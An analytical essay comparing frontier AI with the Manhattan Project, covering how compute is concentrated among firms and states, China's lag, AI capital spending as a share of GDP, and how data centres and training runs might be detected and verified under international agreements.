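Measuring by state instead of by company multiplies the index by more than four, while including smuggled chips changes it far less. The Federation of American Scientists counted about 12,200 nuclear warheads in early 2025, of which Russia and the United States held 87 per cent. Applying the same formula to its figures for all nine nuclear-armed states gives about 3,800, so AI compute is now more concentrated among states than nuclear warheads are. The comparison is imperfect because compute is a means of production and a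 warhead is a finished weapon, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that AI, unlike the bomb, is scattered across the world.

Chip ownership is also an imperfect guide to who builds models. Epoch AI's data attribute rented compute to the chips' owner, and its *AI Chip Owners* explains that OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of what they use. OpenAI rents mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and the cloud company CoreWeave, and Anthropic mainly from Amazon and Google. Two of the three leading labs therefore depend on other companies for hardware, and Anthropic rents some of its hardware from a competitor, Google.

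Conversely, some companies have the chips but no leading model. Epoch AI finds that much of the world's AI compute is not used by the top labs, although their share is growing. Amazon, Meta and Microsoft could each train a frontier-sized model on hardware they own. They resemble Sweden or Japan in Kennedy's forecast, except that those countries had strong political reasons to hold back, whereas these companies have been trying to build leading models. Presumably they lack the expertise or are unwilling to take chips away from paying customers. Including them brings the number of potential builders above three, but the additional ones are again mostly American.

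### Horinger and Colossus 2

National shares do not show whether anyone outside the United States has enough chips in one place for the largest training runs. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) estimates how many chips are in the working buildings of one of China's biggest AI data centres, which Huawei runs at Horinger in Inner Mongolia. The estimate is about 105,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips, each with 0.76 times the computing power of an H100, and 8,000 of an older type, or about 81,000 H100-equivalents in total. The world's largest site, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, has about 14 times as much capacity.

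Their estimate is rough, with a 90 per cent range for Horinger of 36,000 to 141,000 H100-equivalents, or about 3 to 12 per cent of Colossus 2. They also found two other Chinese sites that probably match or slightly exceed Horinger. The 7 per cent compares only the hardware in two buildings. On the figures above, China's total compute is closer to a fifth or a third of America's.

A site of this size can still train a serious model. At the efficiency Berg and Ho assume, which Huawei's chips may not reach, Horinger could repeat the Grok 3 training run in about 140 days. But it could not keep pace with the leaders. Epoch AI records that a Google site in Nebraska was the world's largest in August 2024, with about 80,000 H100-equivalents. Horinger reached that level two years later, in August 2026.

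The delay will probably get longer. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) projects that the site will reach 141,000 H100-equivalents in early 2028, a figure SpaceX's first Colossus had passed by February 2025. The computing capacity of the largest site has doubled every seven months, and the record has moved between Google, SpaceX, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta, so here too many companies in a single country are competing.

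### Months against years

The critics have a much better case on timing. Since 2023 Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months in Epoch AI's index, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb 49 months after the United States, seven times the average Chinese lag. It tested a two-stage hydrogen bomb in November 1955, three years after the United States did. Britain, France and China took far longer to test their first bombs.

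A lag in months measures how long a follower takes to match a score after the leader first reaches it, so it depends on the tests and the follower chosen. CAISI (2026) put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier. Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models have trailed closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. For cyber capabilities, such as finding and exploiting software flaws, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives six to seven months, and Britain's AI Security Institute found four to seven, as reported in Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026). All these estimates compare released models, so a lab that holds back its best work looks less advanced than it is. Caixin Global cites a gap of only 2.7 per cent between the top American and Chinese models, but this is harder to interpret because a few points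 on a test can represent anything from a week's to a year's progress.

Adjusting for the pace of AI, as defenders of the analogy might propose, seems unlikely to make today's American lead anything like the nuclear monopoly of 1945–49. If the largest data centre doubles in capacity every seven months, a follower seven months behind is one doubling behind. The early nuclear gap was larger by the same measure. The American stockpile grew from two bombs at the end of 1945 to about 170 in 1949, more than six doublings, when the Soviet Union had just tested its first. The comparison is weak evidence, because a stockpile and a data centre are different things.

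The lag in models is also much shorter than the two-year lag in the size of the largest sites. Better training methods surely explain part of the difference, as does access to chips outside China. The House Committee on Homeland Security (2026) also found that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models, which developers can do by collecting a stronger model's answers and training their own model to imitate them. The committee wants to promote American models, so it has reason to stress this, and extraction cannot explain all of the progress because developers still have to train the imitating model. But if the finding is even half right, Chinese developers are close behind partly because American developers sell access to their models.

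The first Soviet bomb was likewise a close copy of the one dropped on Nagasaki, thanks to spies at Los Alamos. The Soviet Union still had to produce the plutonium, so the stolen design saved it perhaps a year or two. An AI developer with enough chips and the answers from a rival's model can get most of the way to matching that model in months.

### Rival firms under one government

If frontier AI has three builders in one country, it matters whether they act together. In 1946 the American government alone could decide whether to build more bombs or share the technology, whereas today Anthropic can delay a model without OpenAI or Google doing the same.

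The risk of a reckless release rises with the number of labs that decide independently. Suppose each lab has a 5 per cent chance in a given year of releasing something it should have withheld. If the labs decide independently, the chance that at least one of *n* labs does so is 1 − 0.95ⁿ, which is 5 per cent for one lab, 14 per cent for three and 68 per cent for Gul's 22. The 5 per cent is invented, and real labs' decisions are hardly independent, because the labs watch each other closely. Competition may well raise the risk, because each lab knows that a rival will take its customers if it waits. The company is therefore the right unit to count when assessing the risk of a reckless release, and by that count AI looks considerably more dispersed than the bomb did in 1946.

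States are the better unit to count when asking who could stop such a release. One American law could bind Anthropic, Google and OpenAI at once, and an agreement with China would cover nearly all the labs close behind them. Klyman and Piliero nearly concede this when they write that the two countries' computing power lets them decide what controls to place on advanced AI. That assumes both governments can direct their companies when they want to, which is a separate question from where the companies are based.

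### Many more can use a model than can build one

Horowitz and Kahn argue in AI Frontiers that if openly available models a little behind the frontier are good enough for most business, criminal and military purposes, controlling a small group of companies would not limit the uses that matter. On this view, the number of companies able to build frontier AI matters little. Nuclear weapons have no equivalent to these openly available models. The closest case is NATO's nuclear sharing, under which a few European allies train pilots to drop American bombs, but the United States keeps custody of the bombs and the president has to authorise their use.

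This objection is correct about open-weight models but less so about closed ones. A company that sells access to a model on its own servers can refuse a customer or withdraw the model, much as the United States can withhold its bombs. It can do neither once it has published the weights, and users can retrain the model to remove its safeguards. The best open-weight models trail the frontier by only months, so even if few companies can build a frontier model today, many people may be able to use an equally capable one next year.

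How much this weakens the analogy depends on the harm in question. Some dangers would come from being ahead, such as a state using the best model to gain a lasting military advantage. That state would need to keep its lead, and last year's model would not help its rivals much. For that danger, the relevant count is still three labs in one country, with a few Chinese labs close behind.

Other dangers begin once a model reaches a fixed level of ability. A model that can give real help to someone making a pathogen does not become safer when a better one appears, and every developer that later reaches the same level adds to the danger. The early nuclear powers are a poor guide here, because each new one had to make its own fissile material and build its own bomb, whereas any number of people can use a single openly released model. No one has a good estimate of how many people do. The House Committee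 on Homeland Security found that Chinese open-weight models are already widely used across the American economy and that much of this use is hard to track.

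## Measuring what each programme costs as a share of national output

Cost may help explain why so few organisations build frontier models. Horowitz and Kahn regard the barrier to entry as low, which we can test by comparing each programme's cost as a share of gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything a country produces in a year. We use shares of GDP rather than dollar totals because American prices have risen many times over since 1945 and the economy has also grown.

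### The wartime benchmark

The Manhattan Project cost $2.2 billion between 1942 and 1946, or $22 billion in 2008 dollars, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs*. That was about fifteen times the original estimate of about $148 million for 1942 to 1944. In the project's peak year, spending on it equalled 1 per cent of federal outlays and 0.4 per cent of GDP.

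The Congressional Research Service dates the Manhattan Project's peak spending to fiscal 1946, which began only five weeks before Hiroshima, but the year is probably wrong. If the project's peak year took 1 per cent of federal spending and 0.4 per cent of GDP, total federal spending was about 40 per cent of GDP. That fits fiscal 1945, the last full year of the war, but by fiscal 1946 the share had fallen to about a quarter. The 0.4 per cent figure looks sound, and implies a peak of roughly $0.9 billion a year.

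Sources differ more about the Apollo moon programme. The Congressional Research Service gives 0.4 per cent of GDP for its peak year, 1966, whereas Berg and Ho use 0.8 per cent, mainly because they count all of NASA. The Congressional Research Service's figures would put the whole agency at only 0.6 per cent, based on Apollo receiving $3.0 billion of NASA's $4.5 billion that year. But the $4.5 billion seems to cover only NASA's research and development account, since the agency's total outlays in 1966 were about $5.9 billion, or close to 0.8 per cent of GDP. A claim that AI costs "as much as Apollo" could therefore mean either 0.4 or 0.8 per cent of GDP.

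### AI spending in 2026

Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft expect capital expenditure of $720–740 billion this year (Fitzgerald, 2026, *Follow the CAPEX*). This is spending on lasting assets, here mostly chips and data centres. Including SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, raises the total to as much as $828 billion (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market*). That is more than four-fifths of what the United States is spending on defence this fiscal year.

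These are company forecasts, and they include warehouses and foreign sites. Klein (2026), in *The Changing Shape of the U.S. AI Capex Boom*, instead uses the national accounts to add up what American businesses spend on computers, telecoms equipment and the shells of data centres. The total reached 2.5 per cent of GDP in the third quarter of 2026, compared with an average of 1.3 per cent from 2009 to 2024.

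Turning the company forecasts into a share requires a current figure for GDP. FRED's *Gross Domestic Product (GDP); Sum of Pieces, Transactions* (2026), a Federal Reserve data series, puts it at $31.1 trillion a year in the third quarter of 2025. In current dollars the economy then grew at annual rates of 4.2, 5.8 and 8.0 per cent in successive quarters, according to BEA, the federal bureau that compiles the accounts. The latest rate, from BEA's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026), is 6.2 per cent. Each annual rate applied for only a quarter of a year, so the calculation takes the fourth root of their product:

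*31.1 × (1.042 × 1.058 × 1.080 × 1.062)^¼ ≈ 33.0*

GDP is therefore about $33 trillion a year. Revisions could change this by about one per cent, too little to matter here.

The midpoint of the four companies' range, $730 billion, is 2.2 per cent of GDP, or five and a half times the Manhattan Project's peak share. The five-company maximum is 2.5 per cent, a little over six times that peak. The match with Klein's figure is a coincidence, because the two figures include different things.

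Just over half of Klein's 2.5 per cent is ordinary spending on computers and networks, of the kind businesses did long before ChatGPT. Subtracting the earlier average of 1.3 per cent leaves 1.2 per cent of output, about $400 billion a year, which is three times the Manhattan Project's peak share of 0.4 per cent. That peak share is rounded, so the true multiple could be anywhere from 2.7 to 3.4. The subtraction assumes that ordinary purchases have kept pace with the economy. If AI has crowded some of them out, its real share is larger.

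### One lab on its own

The whole industry may be the wrong comparison for a single project. Anthropic's filing to sell shares to the public, first published in October 2026 and amended in November, provides figures for one frontier lab. Its operating expenses rose from $10.6 billion in the second quarter to $17.5 billion in the third, according to *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). Four quarters at the third-quarter rate would total $70 billion, or 0.21 per cent of GDP, about half the Manhattan Project's peak share.

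Anthropic's third-quarter expenses were unusually high because they included $5.0 billion of computing capacity rented at short notice and $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for matching employees' donations (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). Its expenses over the first nine months of 2026 were $34.5 billion, a yearly rate of $46 billion, or 0.14 per cent of GDP. OpenAI spent $34 billion in 2025, about 0.11 per cent of that year's GDP, based on press reports cited in Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*.

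| Measure | Yearly amount | Share of US GDP | Multiple of Manhattan peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five companies' capital expenditure, maximum | $828 billion | 2.5% | 6.3 |
| Four companies' capital expenditure, midpoint | $730 billion | 2.2% | 5.5 |
| Klein's measure, less the 2009–2024 average | $400 billion | 1.2% | 3.0 |
| Anthropic's expenses, third quarter × 4 | $70 billion | 0.21% | 0.5 |
| OpenAI's expenses, 2025 | $34 billion | 0.11% | 0.3 |

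The lab and industry figures overlap because the labs' rent helps the cloud companies recover the cost of their data centres. Adding the rows together would count the same chips twice.

Anthropic's costs are also set to rise. It has committed to spending about $895.4 billion, nearly all on compute and infrastructure. Of this, $69.8 billion falls due by the end of September 2027 and $447.5 billion by the end of 2030, according to MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026). The payments up to 2030 average about $105 billion a year, or 0.3 per cent of today's GDP, excluding researchers' pay.

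Each of the big four already exceeds the wartime share. Even Meta, which plans to spend the least of the four and has no leading model, expects capital expenditure of $135–145 billion this year. The midpoint of that range is 0.42 per cent of GDP.

### What the corrections do

Some of the companies' capital expenditure has little to do with AI. Amazon's cloud division accounted for $51.1 billion of the company's $78.7 billion in the third quarter, or 65 per cent. (The 73 per cent in Fitzgerald's text does not match those dollar amounts.) Most of the rest presumably went on warehouses and delivery. Removing 35 per cent of Amazon's planned $220 billion lowers the four-company total to about $653 billion and the multiple of the Manhattan peak from 5.5 to 4.9. The cloud division also runs ordinary websites and databases, so a full correction would lower the multiple further.

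American companies build some data centres in other countries, which inflates the company totals but not Klein's measure, since that covers investment in the United States. Data centres in the United States also contain a lot of imported equipment, and Econbrowser's *U.S. GDP grows more in Q3* (2026) points out that AI investment therefore added less to GDP than its size suggests. Subtracting imports makes sense when measuring how much of its own labour and industry a country has diverted, but not when measuring how much it is willing to pay. Even if imports are subtracted, they would have to make up two-thirds of Klein's extra 1.2 per cent before the remainder fell to the Manhattan Project's 0.4.

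Capital expenditure leaves out researchers' pay, electricity and other running costs, whereas the wartime total included wages and operations. Adding these costs raises the AI share only slightly. Computing and infrastructure made up more than half of Anthropic's expenses in the first nine months of the year, so its other expenses were less than $23 billion on an annualised basis. Three labs with other expenses that high would add at most 0.2 per cent of GDP.

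However, rising prices and supplier profits make AI's share of GDP overstate its use of workers and materials. Baker (2026) notes in *Five Takeaways from the Third Quarter GDP Report* that computer prices rose at an annual rate of 13.1 per cent in the third quarter. Some of the growth in spending therefore bought no additional computing. A good deal of the money is also profit for Nvidia and other suppliers, whereas DuPont charged only its costs plus one dollar for its work at Hanford.

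Relative to output, the four companies are spending the equivalent of a little over two Manhattan Projects in 2026, which is still remarkable. Their investment this year comes to 2.2 per cent of GDP, while the entire project cost about 1 per cent of one year's GDP in 1945. The most misleading comparison sets one year of AI spending against the whole project in dollars. The project cost roughly $34 billion in today's money, so the companies appear to be paying for more than 20 Manhattan Projects this year, about ten times the figure relative to output. Most of that multiple comes from the growth of the economy since 1945.

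### Plants then, data centres now

Both programmes put most of their money into production plant. *Atomic Audit* (1998), edited by Stephen Schwartz, gives the usual breakdown of the wartime budget, covering about $1.9 billion spent up to the end of 1945. About 63 per cent went to the enrichment site at Oak Ridge, about 21 per cent to the plutonium works at Hanford and 4 per cent to the laboratory at Los Alamos.

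Google's spending on technical infrastructure in the third quarter was about 65 per cent servers and networking equipment and 35 per cent data centres. Because capital expenditure excludes most of what a research laboratory costs, these figures make the spending look even more lopsided than the wartime programme's. Anthropic's accounts allow a fairer comparison. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) reports that the company spent that amount in the first half of 2026. This was 53 per cent of its expenses of about $17.0 billion, whereas Oak Ridge and Hanford accounted for more than 80 per cent of the Manhattan Project's spending. The two patterns are similar, but less so than a comparison of data centres with enrichment plants suggests. Some of Anthropic's computing is also used to answer customers, and the Manhattan Project had no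 equivalent expense.

AI hardware also needs replacing sooner. Google expects its servers to last six years. If 65 per cent of the four companies' $730 billion goes on equipment that lasts as long, replacing this year's equipment at the same price would cost about $79 billion a year, or 0.24 per cent of GDP. A company has to keep buying hardware to stay at the frontier, whereas the United States could have stopped producing fissile material in 1946 and kept the bombs it had.

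Both programmes also paid for duplication. The Manhattan Project enriched uranium and produced plutonium in parallel because nobody knew which would work. Its leaders chose that duplication and could end it, while AI companies build similar data centres because they are competing.

### What a national project could buy

Berg and Ho's estimate for a consolidated American project, made in July 2025, shows what the same money might achieve under one management. They took NASA's 0.8 per cent of GDP as their budget, which was then $244 billion a year; the Manhattan Project's share would have given $122 billion. They assumed that 80 per cent of the money would buy hardware and that each dollar would buy 2.2 × 10¹⁰ operations per second, improving by 30 per cent a year. After three years of purchases, the chips would train one model for 100 days (8.64 million seconds) at 40 per cent of their top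 speed, using a less precise number format that doubles that speed:

*0.8 × (1 + 1.3 + 1.3²) × 2.44 × 10¹¹ × 2.2 × 10¹⁰ × 8.64 × 10⁶ × 0.4 × 2 ≈ 1.2 × 10²⁹ FLOP*

This is about 5,700 times the compute that trained GPT-4. A second calculation, which extended the trend in Nvidia's sales, gave about 3 × 10²⁹, and the headline figure of 2 × 10²⁹ lies between the two. With the Manhattan Project's share of GDP, the formula gives 6 × 10²⁸.

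Private companies' $730 billion this year is three times the yearly budget that Berg and Ho assumed for a national project. If 65 per cent of it buys servers and networking equipment, the same formula gives about 7 × 10²⁸ FLOP from this year's purchases alone, even if a dollar buys no more computing power than before. A national project could therefore reach the scale Berg and Ho had in mind without raising an Apollo-sized budget, but it would need control of chips that companies have already bought and are using for their customers.

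The calculation is generous in other ways. Berg and Ho left out how much so large a demand would raise chip prices, and the recent rise in computer prices suggests the effect could be large. They also warned that developers have to make smaller trial runs before a giant one, which takes time however much money is available.

### Whether private investment counts

The main objection to all these ratios is that private companies are investing separately and for profit, and will stop if investors lose confidence. The Manhattan Project had no investors, and by February 1944 congressional leaders had given it what the Congressional Research Service calls essentially a "blank check", though they knew almost nothing about it.

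The AI boom is already showing signs of strain. In the third quarter, all the companies in Quiroz-Gutierrez's total except Microsoft, four of the five, spent more on capital investment than their operations brought in. On 30 October the companies in the Nasdaq 100 share index lost more than $1 trillion in value, partly because of worries about AI spending, though a poor forecast from the chipmaker Intel also contributed. Baker thinks the boom dominates investment so much that the whole economy is vulnerable if it collapses.

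Companies would take longer to stop spending on AI than a bad day on the stock market suggests. Google had $924 billion of future purchase commitments at the end of September, and Amazon, Google and Meta have all signalled higher spending in 2027. Anthropic's commitments run to 2045. According to its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), Anthropic planned in November to sell about 801 million new shares at $70 to $78 each, which would raise $56–63 billion. Contracts can be renegotiated, and a company that runs out of money cannot honour them. But government funding is not permanent either, and for the Manhattan Project and Apollo it fell almost as fast as it had risen.

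The reply is stronger on what the spending shows. The government was the customer for both the bomb and the moon landing. Partly for that reason, the Congressional Research Service doubted that either was a good model for energy research, whose products have to sell. AI products have to sell too. A high share of GDP does not show who directs the money or whether there is a common national purpose, and it does not make something a weapon. British investors, for example, put several per cent of national income a year into railways in the 1840s.

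None of this lowers the price of entry, which is what Horowitz and Kahn's claim is about. Their best evidence is probably Anthropic. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the company had raised $141 billion and still held $131 billion. It had therefore reached the frontier while spending only about $10 billion of its investors' money. This was possible because cloud companies had paid for most of the data centres and because customers now cover nearly all its costs, with $17.0 billion of revenue in the third quarter. A newcomer would have to find both cloud companies willing to pay for data centres and enough customers to cover its costs.

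A government without such customers would have to pay the full cost of keeping up with the leading developers. Anthropic's current spending rate of $70 billion a year would be more than 5 per cent of the output of the Netherlands, over ten times the share that the United States devoted to the bomb at its peak. Matching a single older model would cost far less. Berg and Ho's hardware prices imply about $45,000 for each installed H100, so the 115,000 chips that could train Grok 3, which led in early 2025, in 100 days would cost roughly $5 billion to buy and less to rent. Many countries and companies could afford that, and the price of matching a given model keeps falling.

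## Checking whether the facilities can be seen from outside

Afina and Lewis contrast intangible software with detectable nuclear material. This contrast is fair for a finished model, which fits on a few disks. It holds much less well for the facility that trains a frontier model, which has to house tens of billions of dollars' worth of chips.

### What shows from the air

A data centre turns nearly all its electricity into heat, so it needs rows of chillers or cooling towers on its roof or along its walls. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) calls this equipment a key reason why outsiders can discover large sites. Epoch AI's *Methodology* adds that lines of backup generators and a substation connecting the site to the grid help to distinguish a data centre from a warehouse.

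Much of the evidence comes from paperwork. Diesel generators pollute, so American data centres normally need an air-quality permit, which gives the number of generators and the power of each. The applications often include blueprints. Companies also publicise their sites, though not always accurately. In April 2025 the developer of a data centre at Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, announced that its steel structures were complete. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* compares this claim with an image from earlier that month that shows unfinished foundations.

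The same study describes xAI's first Colossus site in Memphis, where the company had permits for 15 gas turbines. Photographs taken from an aircraft in April 2025 showed 35. After public complaints, xAI began removing the extra turbines. Treaty inspectors would also compare what was declared with what photographs show, although few countries that might break a treaty would let their critics photograph sites from the air.

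### From cooling fans to chips

Epoch AI starts from the cooling equipment. Using the specifications of hundreds of products, its researchers worked out how much heat a unit of a given type and size can remove. They then estimate the site's IT power, meaning the electrical capacity available to the computing equipment:

*IT power = cooling capacity per unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead*

The overhead allows for heat from lighting and power supplies. Multiplying IT power by roughly 1.2 to 1.4 gives the capacity of the whole facility, including cooling.

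The model can be checked against one of Google's buildings in Omaha, Nebraska, which has seven cooling towers with two 5.5-metre fans each. From these, the model gives 210.5 megawatts of cooling. According to a permit, the towers handle 144,480 gallons of water a minute. At the industry's standard rate of three gallons a minute per "cooling tower ton", and 4,396 watts per ton, that comes to 211.7 megawatts. The close agreement is partly luck, since the specifications alone would allow errors of up to a factor of two.

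The OpenAI site at Abilene, Texas, where Oracle owns the chips, illustrates the whole method. According to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*, land clearing began at the end of May 2024. The first building was running by late September 2025, the second by December, and the next two by about May 2026. Each building has about 103 megawatts of IT power, enough for some 50,000 of Nvidia's newer chips at around 2,060 watts each, including servers and networking. Each of these chips is equivalent to about 2.5 H100s, so a building holds roughly 125,000 H100-equivalents (Epoch's figure is 127,000). Eight buildings total 824 megawatts and just over a million H100-equivalents.

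Epoch's six sources for the power of the whole facility ranged from 139 to 190 megawatts per building. Epoch settled on 147, which gives Abilene a total capacity of about 1.18 gigawatts, within a range of 1.11 to 1.52. Across all its sites, Epoch expects 80 per cent of its IT power estimates to fall within a factor of 1.4 of the truth. For Abilene that would mean IT power of anywhere from 590 to 1,150 megawatts, but the real uncertainty is probably smaller. Oracle told investors in September that it had delivered six buildings with 618 megawatts, or exactly 103 each. Nobody has confirmed the last two buildings, but Epoch assumes that they were running by November because an earlier one had taken seven months from the same stage.

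The method can also produce large errors. Epoch first estimated 1.5 gigawatts for a Microsoft building in Wisconsin, far too much for its size, because the researchers had mistaken one type of cooler for another.

Abilene is an easy case, since its owners publish so much. Huawei's site at Horinger is a better guide to what outsiders could learn about a rival. Cottier and Bye estimated 286 megawatts of IT power across four buildings there. To tell whether the buildings were working, they relied on what seemed to be water vapour above a cooling tower and on the coloured "ghosts" that moving fans leave in an image. They had to infer the chips from Huawei's sales, and the top of their range for computing capacity is about four times the bottom. An inspector could not enforce a numerical limit with an estimate that uncertain, but it is enough to show that Horinger has far less computing capacity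 than Colossus 2.

### Sites that nobody has announced

Watching a known site is easier than finding an unknown one, and the Federation of American Scientists thinks satellite images are poorly suited to finding unknown sites. Epoch AI estimates that its list covers 46 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90 per cent range of 30 to 79 per cent. The rest is not necessarily secret, since many sites are small or researchers have not yet looked at them. Still, the public record can be very poor. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) reports that published estimates of China's total data-centre capacity, including non-AI uses, differ by a factor of 15. Its own building-by-building count is more than 24 gigawatts.

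Intelligence agencies can do better, with sharper satellites, intercepted communications and informants. Even so, *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) concludes that nobody could rule out a hidden site of 100,000 H100-equivalents, although concealing one would be difficult. Such a site would draw about 130 megawatts, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), which suggests monitoring power grids as one way to look for it. A site that size could repeat the Grok 3 training run in under four months. But Grok 3 led the field in early 2025, and Abilene is now ten times as large as the hypothetical site. Outsiders can therefore be fairly confident of noticing a site big enough to train today's frontier models, and less confident of noticing one that could match the frontier of two years ago.

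They would usually get some warning too. The sites Epoch AI tracked in 2025 took between one and 3.6 years from the start of construction to reach a gigawatt. Smaller projects can move faster. Berg and Ho note that xAI built its first Colossus cluster in just over four months.

### What observers missed in nuclear history

Nuclear facilities are not always as easy to detect from outside as the critics imply. During the Second World War, the K-25 enrichment building at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, was nearly half a mile long, and the town beside the works grew to about 75,000 people. Yet Germany and Japan seem never to have identified the site, because neither could photograph it from the air. The Soviet Union knew about the project from its spies.

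In July 1949 American intelligence estimated that the first Soviet bomb would most probably be ready in mid-1953, and in mid-1950 at the earliest. The Soviets tested one eight weeks later. Washington found out because a US Air Force weather plane flying between Japan and Alaska collected radioactive debris on its filters on 3 September. The reactor that made the plutonium had been running in the Urals since June 1948. American intelligence had misjudged the programme by years but still detected the explosion. A training run releases no debris that could drift across a border, so observers who missed an AI programme could not detect it this way later and would depend more heavily on finding the facility.

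Later programmes also escaped notice. Allison and Herzog (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, point out that international inspectors largely missed Iraq's extensive secret programme until 1991. The inspectors were looking at the sites Iraq had declared. In November 2010 North Korea showed visiting American scientists a hall at Yongbyon that it said contained 2,000 centrifuges. Foreign analysts had been photographing the Yongbyon complex from space for decades. Syria began building a reactor in about 2001. American analysts saw the building in satellite images but did not know what it was until Israel obtained photographs of the inside in 2007, a few months before bombing it.

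Detection has also succeeded. American, British and French leaders exposed Iran's underground enrichment plant at Fordow in 2009, more than two years before it began to enrich uranium. Allison and Herzog think that detection worked well for most of the period after the Cold War, because fissile material is hard to get and large plants are hard to hide. Final assembly of a weapon can take place in a small laboratory, so monitoring has concentrated on fissile material.

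### Gigawatts and kilowatts

Power use gives a common scale for comparing these plants. New York City uses about 50,000 gigawatt-hours a year, which Berg and Ho divide by the 8,760 hours in a year to get an average of 5.7 gigawatts.

Enrichment plants measure their output in separative work units (SWU), a unit of the effort needed to separate the two forms of uranium. The World Nuclear Association, an industry body, gives about 2,500 kilowatt-hours per SWU for gaseous diffusion, the process used at K-25, and about 50 for modern centrifuges. France's Georges Besse diffusion plant, which closed in 2012, had a capacity of 10.8 million SWU a year:

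*10.8 million × 2,500 kWh ÷ 8,760 hours ≈ 3.1 million kW, or 3.1 gigawatts*

The North Koreans told their visitors that the Yongbyon hall could produce 8,000 SWU a year, enough for about 40 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, or one or two bombs. With modern centrifuges, which use about 50 kilowatt-hours per SWU, the hall would draw an average of 46 kilowatts (8,000 × 50 ÷ 8,760 hours in a year). North Korea's centrifuges are surely less efficient, so the table also allows for five times as much power. For Abilene, the table uses the total capacity of 1.18 gigawatts and Epoch AI's finding that data centres typically draw an average of 60 to 80 per cent of their capacity.

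| Facility | Calculation | Average power |
|---|---|---|
| Georges Besse diffusion plant, France | 10.8 million SWU × 2,500 kWh ÷ 8,760 h | 3,100 MW |
| Abilene data centre, Texas | 1,180 MW × 60–80% | 710–940 MW |
| Yongbyon centrifuge hall, North Korea | 8,000 SWU × 50–250 kWh ÷ 8,760 h | 0.05–0.23 MW |

A frontier data centre's power draw is closer to that of the diffusion plants than to that of the centrifuge hall. Abilene draws between a quarter and a third as much as the French plant did, and three to four times the full output of the 238-megawatt power station that the Manhattan Project built for K-25. It draws thousands of times as much as the centrifuge hall, which uses about as much electricity as five to 22 eight-chip H100 servers.

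Afina and Lewis's contrast is therefore backwards when applied to production plants. A state can now pursue a bomb in an ordinary-looking building because centrifuges cut the power needed for enrichment by a factor of about 50. AI facilities could also become hard to recognise from outside if leading models came to need much less hardware.

### What the chips are doing

Moving fans do not reveal what the chips inside are computing. The Federation of American Scientists concedes this, and Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) warns that a data centre may run many jobs at once for different users. At an enrichment plant, an inspector can wipe a surface and measure how far stray uranium particles have been enriched, but computation leaves no such residue to test. This is the strongest form of the critics' objection, and better satellites will not answer it.

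Electricity use might help outsiders tell whether a facility is training AI. In a large training run, thousands of chips calculate together, pause to exchange results, and start again about once a second. Their power use rises and falls in the same rhythm, whereas chips serving customers have no shared rhythm. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, tested whether a meter on a facility's supply could pick up this pattern. The meter detected at least 96 per cent of training runs that the operator had not tried to disguise, with false alarms in 1 per cent of cases.

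Those results come from simulated data. The meter responds to the rhythm, so other machinery with a similar cycle can set it off. Each observation lasted five minutes, and a day has 288 five-minute periods, so an inspector could expect about three false alarms a day at a site that was not training anything. The inspector would need longer records to support an accusation.

In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) used real measurements, though only from one chip running a small model. He recorded the chip's current during permitted work, fitted a statistical model to the recordings, and flagged anything that looked different. The check caught at least 99.9 per cent of the periods of prohibited training and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. It depends on a complete and honest record of what is permitted, and it would have to be extended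 to sites with hundreds of thousands of chips.

Inspectors enforcing an agreement would have to establish more than whether training is going on. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides their job into two parts: checking that a country's declared uses are what it says they are and obey the rules, and checking that there are no undeclared uses, at either known or hidden data centres. Satellites help only with the search for hidden data centres.

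Baker and colleagues propose security features in the chips, devices that tap the data passing between chips, and sensors such as power meters, alongside whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and ordinary intelligence work. They think these methods could eventually give states reliable verification. But many of the devices do not exist yet or have not faced serious attempts to defeat them, and until they have, Baker and colleagues expect that a determined state could probably get round them. The methods that rely on people need little preparation, but nobody knows how well they would work. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording the traffic between a data centre and the outside world in a form that both sides could trust, but the design is still a schematic.

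One of these proposals resembles nuclear accounting. An inspectorate would rerun samples of the declared work on its own secure computers, add up the compute that all the declared work should have taken, and compare the total with an estimate from the sensors. The margin of error would determine how large a training run this could detect. Abilene's million H100-equivalents, at the 40 per cent efficiency that Berg and Ho assume, could perform about 3.5 × 10²⁷ operations in 100 days. A training run the size of Grok 3's would be 11 per cent of that, and one the size of GPT-4's only 0.6 per cent. Accounts accurate to 5 per cent could therefore support a rule about the largest runs, but not one about models at GPT-4's scale.

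The IAEA has the same difficulty with large plutonium plants. Japan's reprocessing plant at Rokkasho is designed to separate about eight tonnes of plutonium a year, so a 1 per cent measurement error would be 80 kilograms, ten times the amount the agency counts as enough for a bomb.

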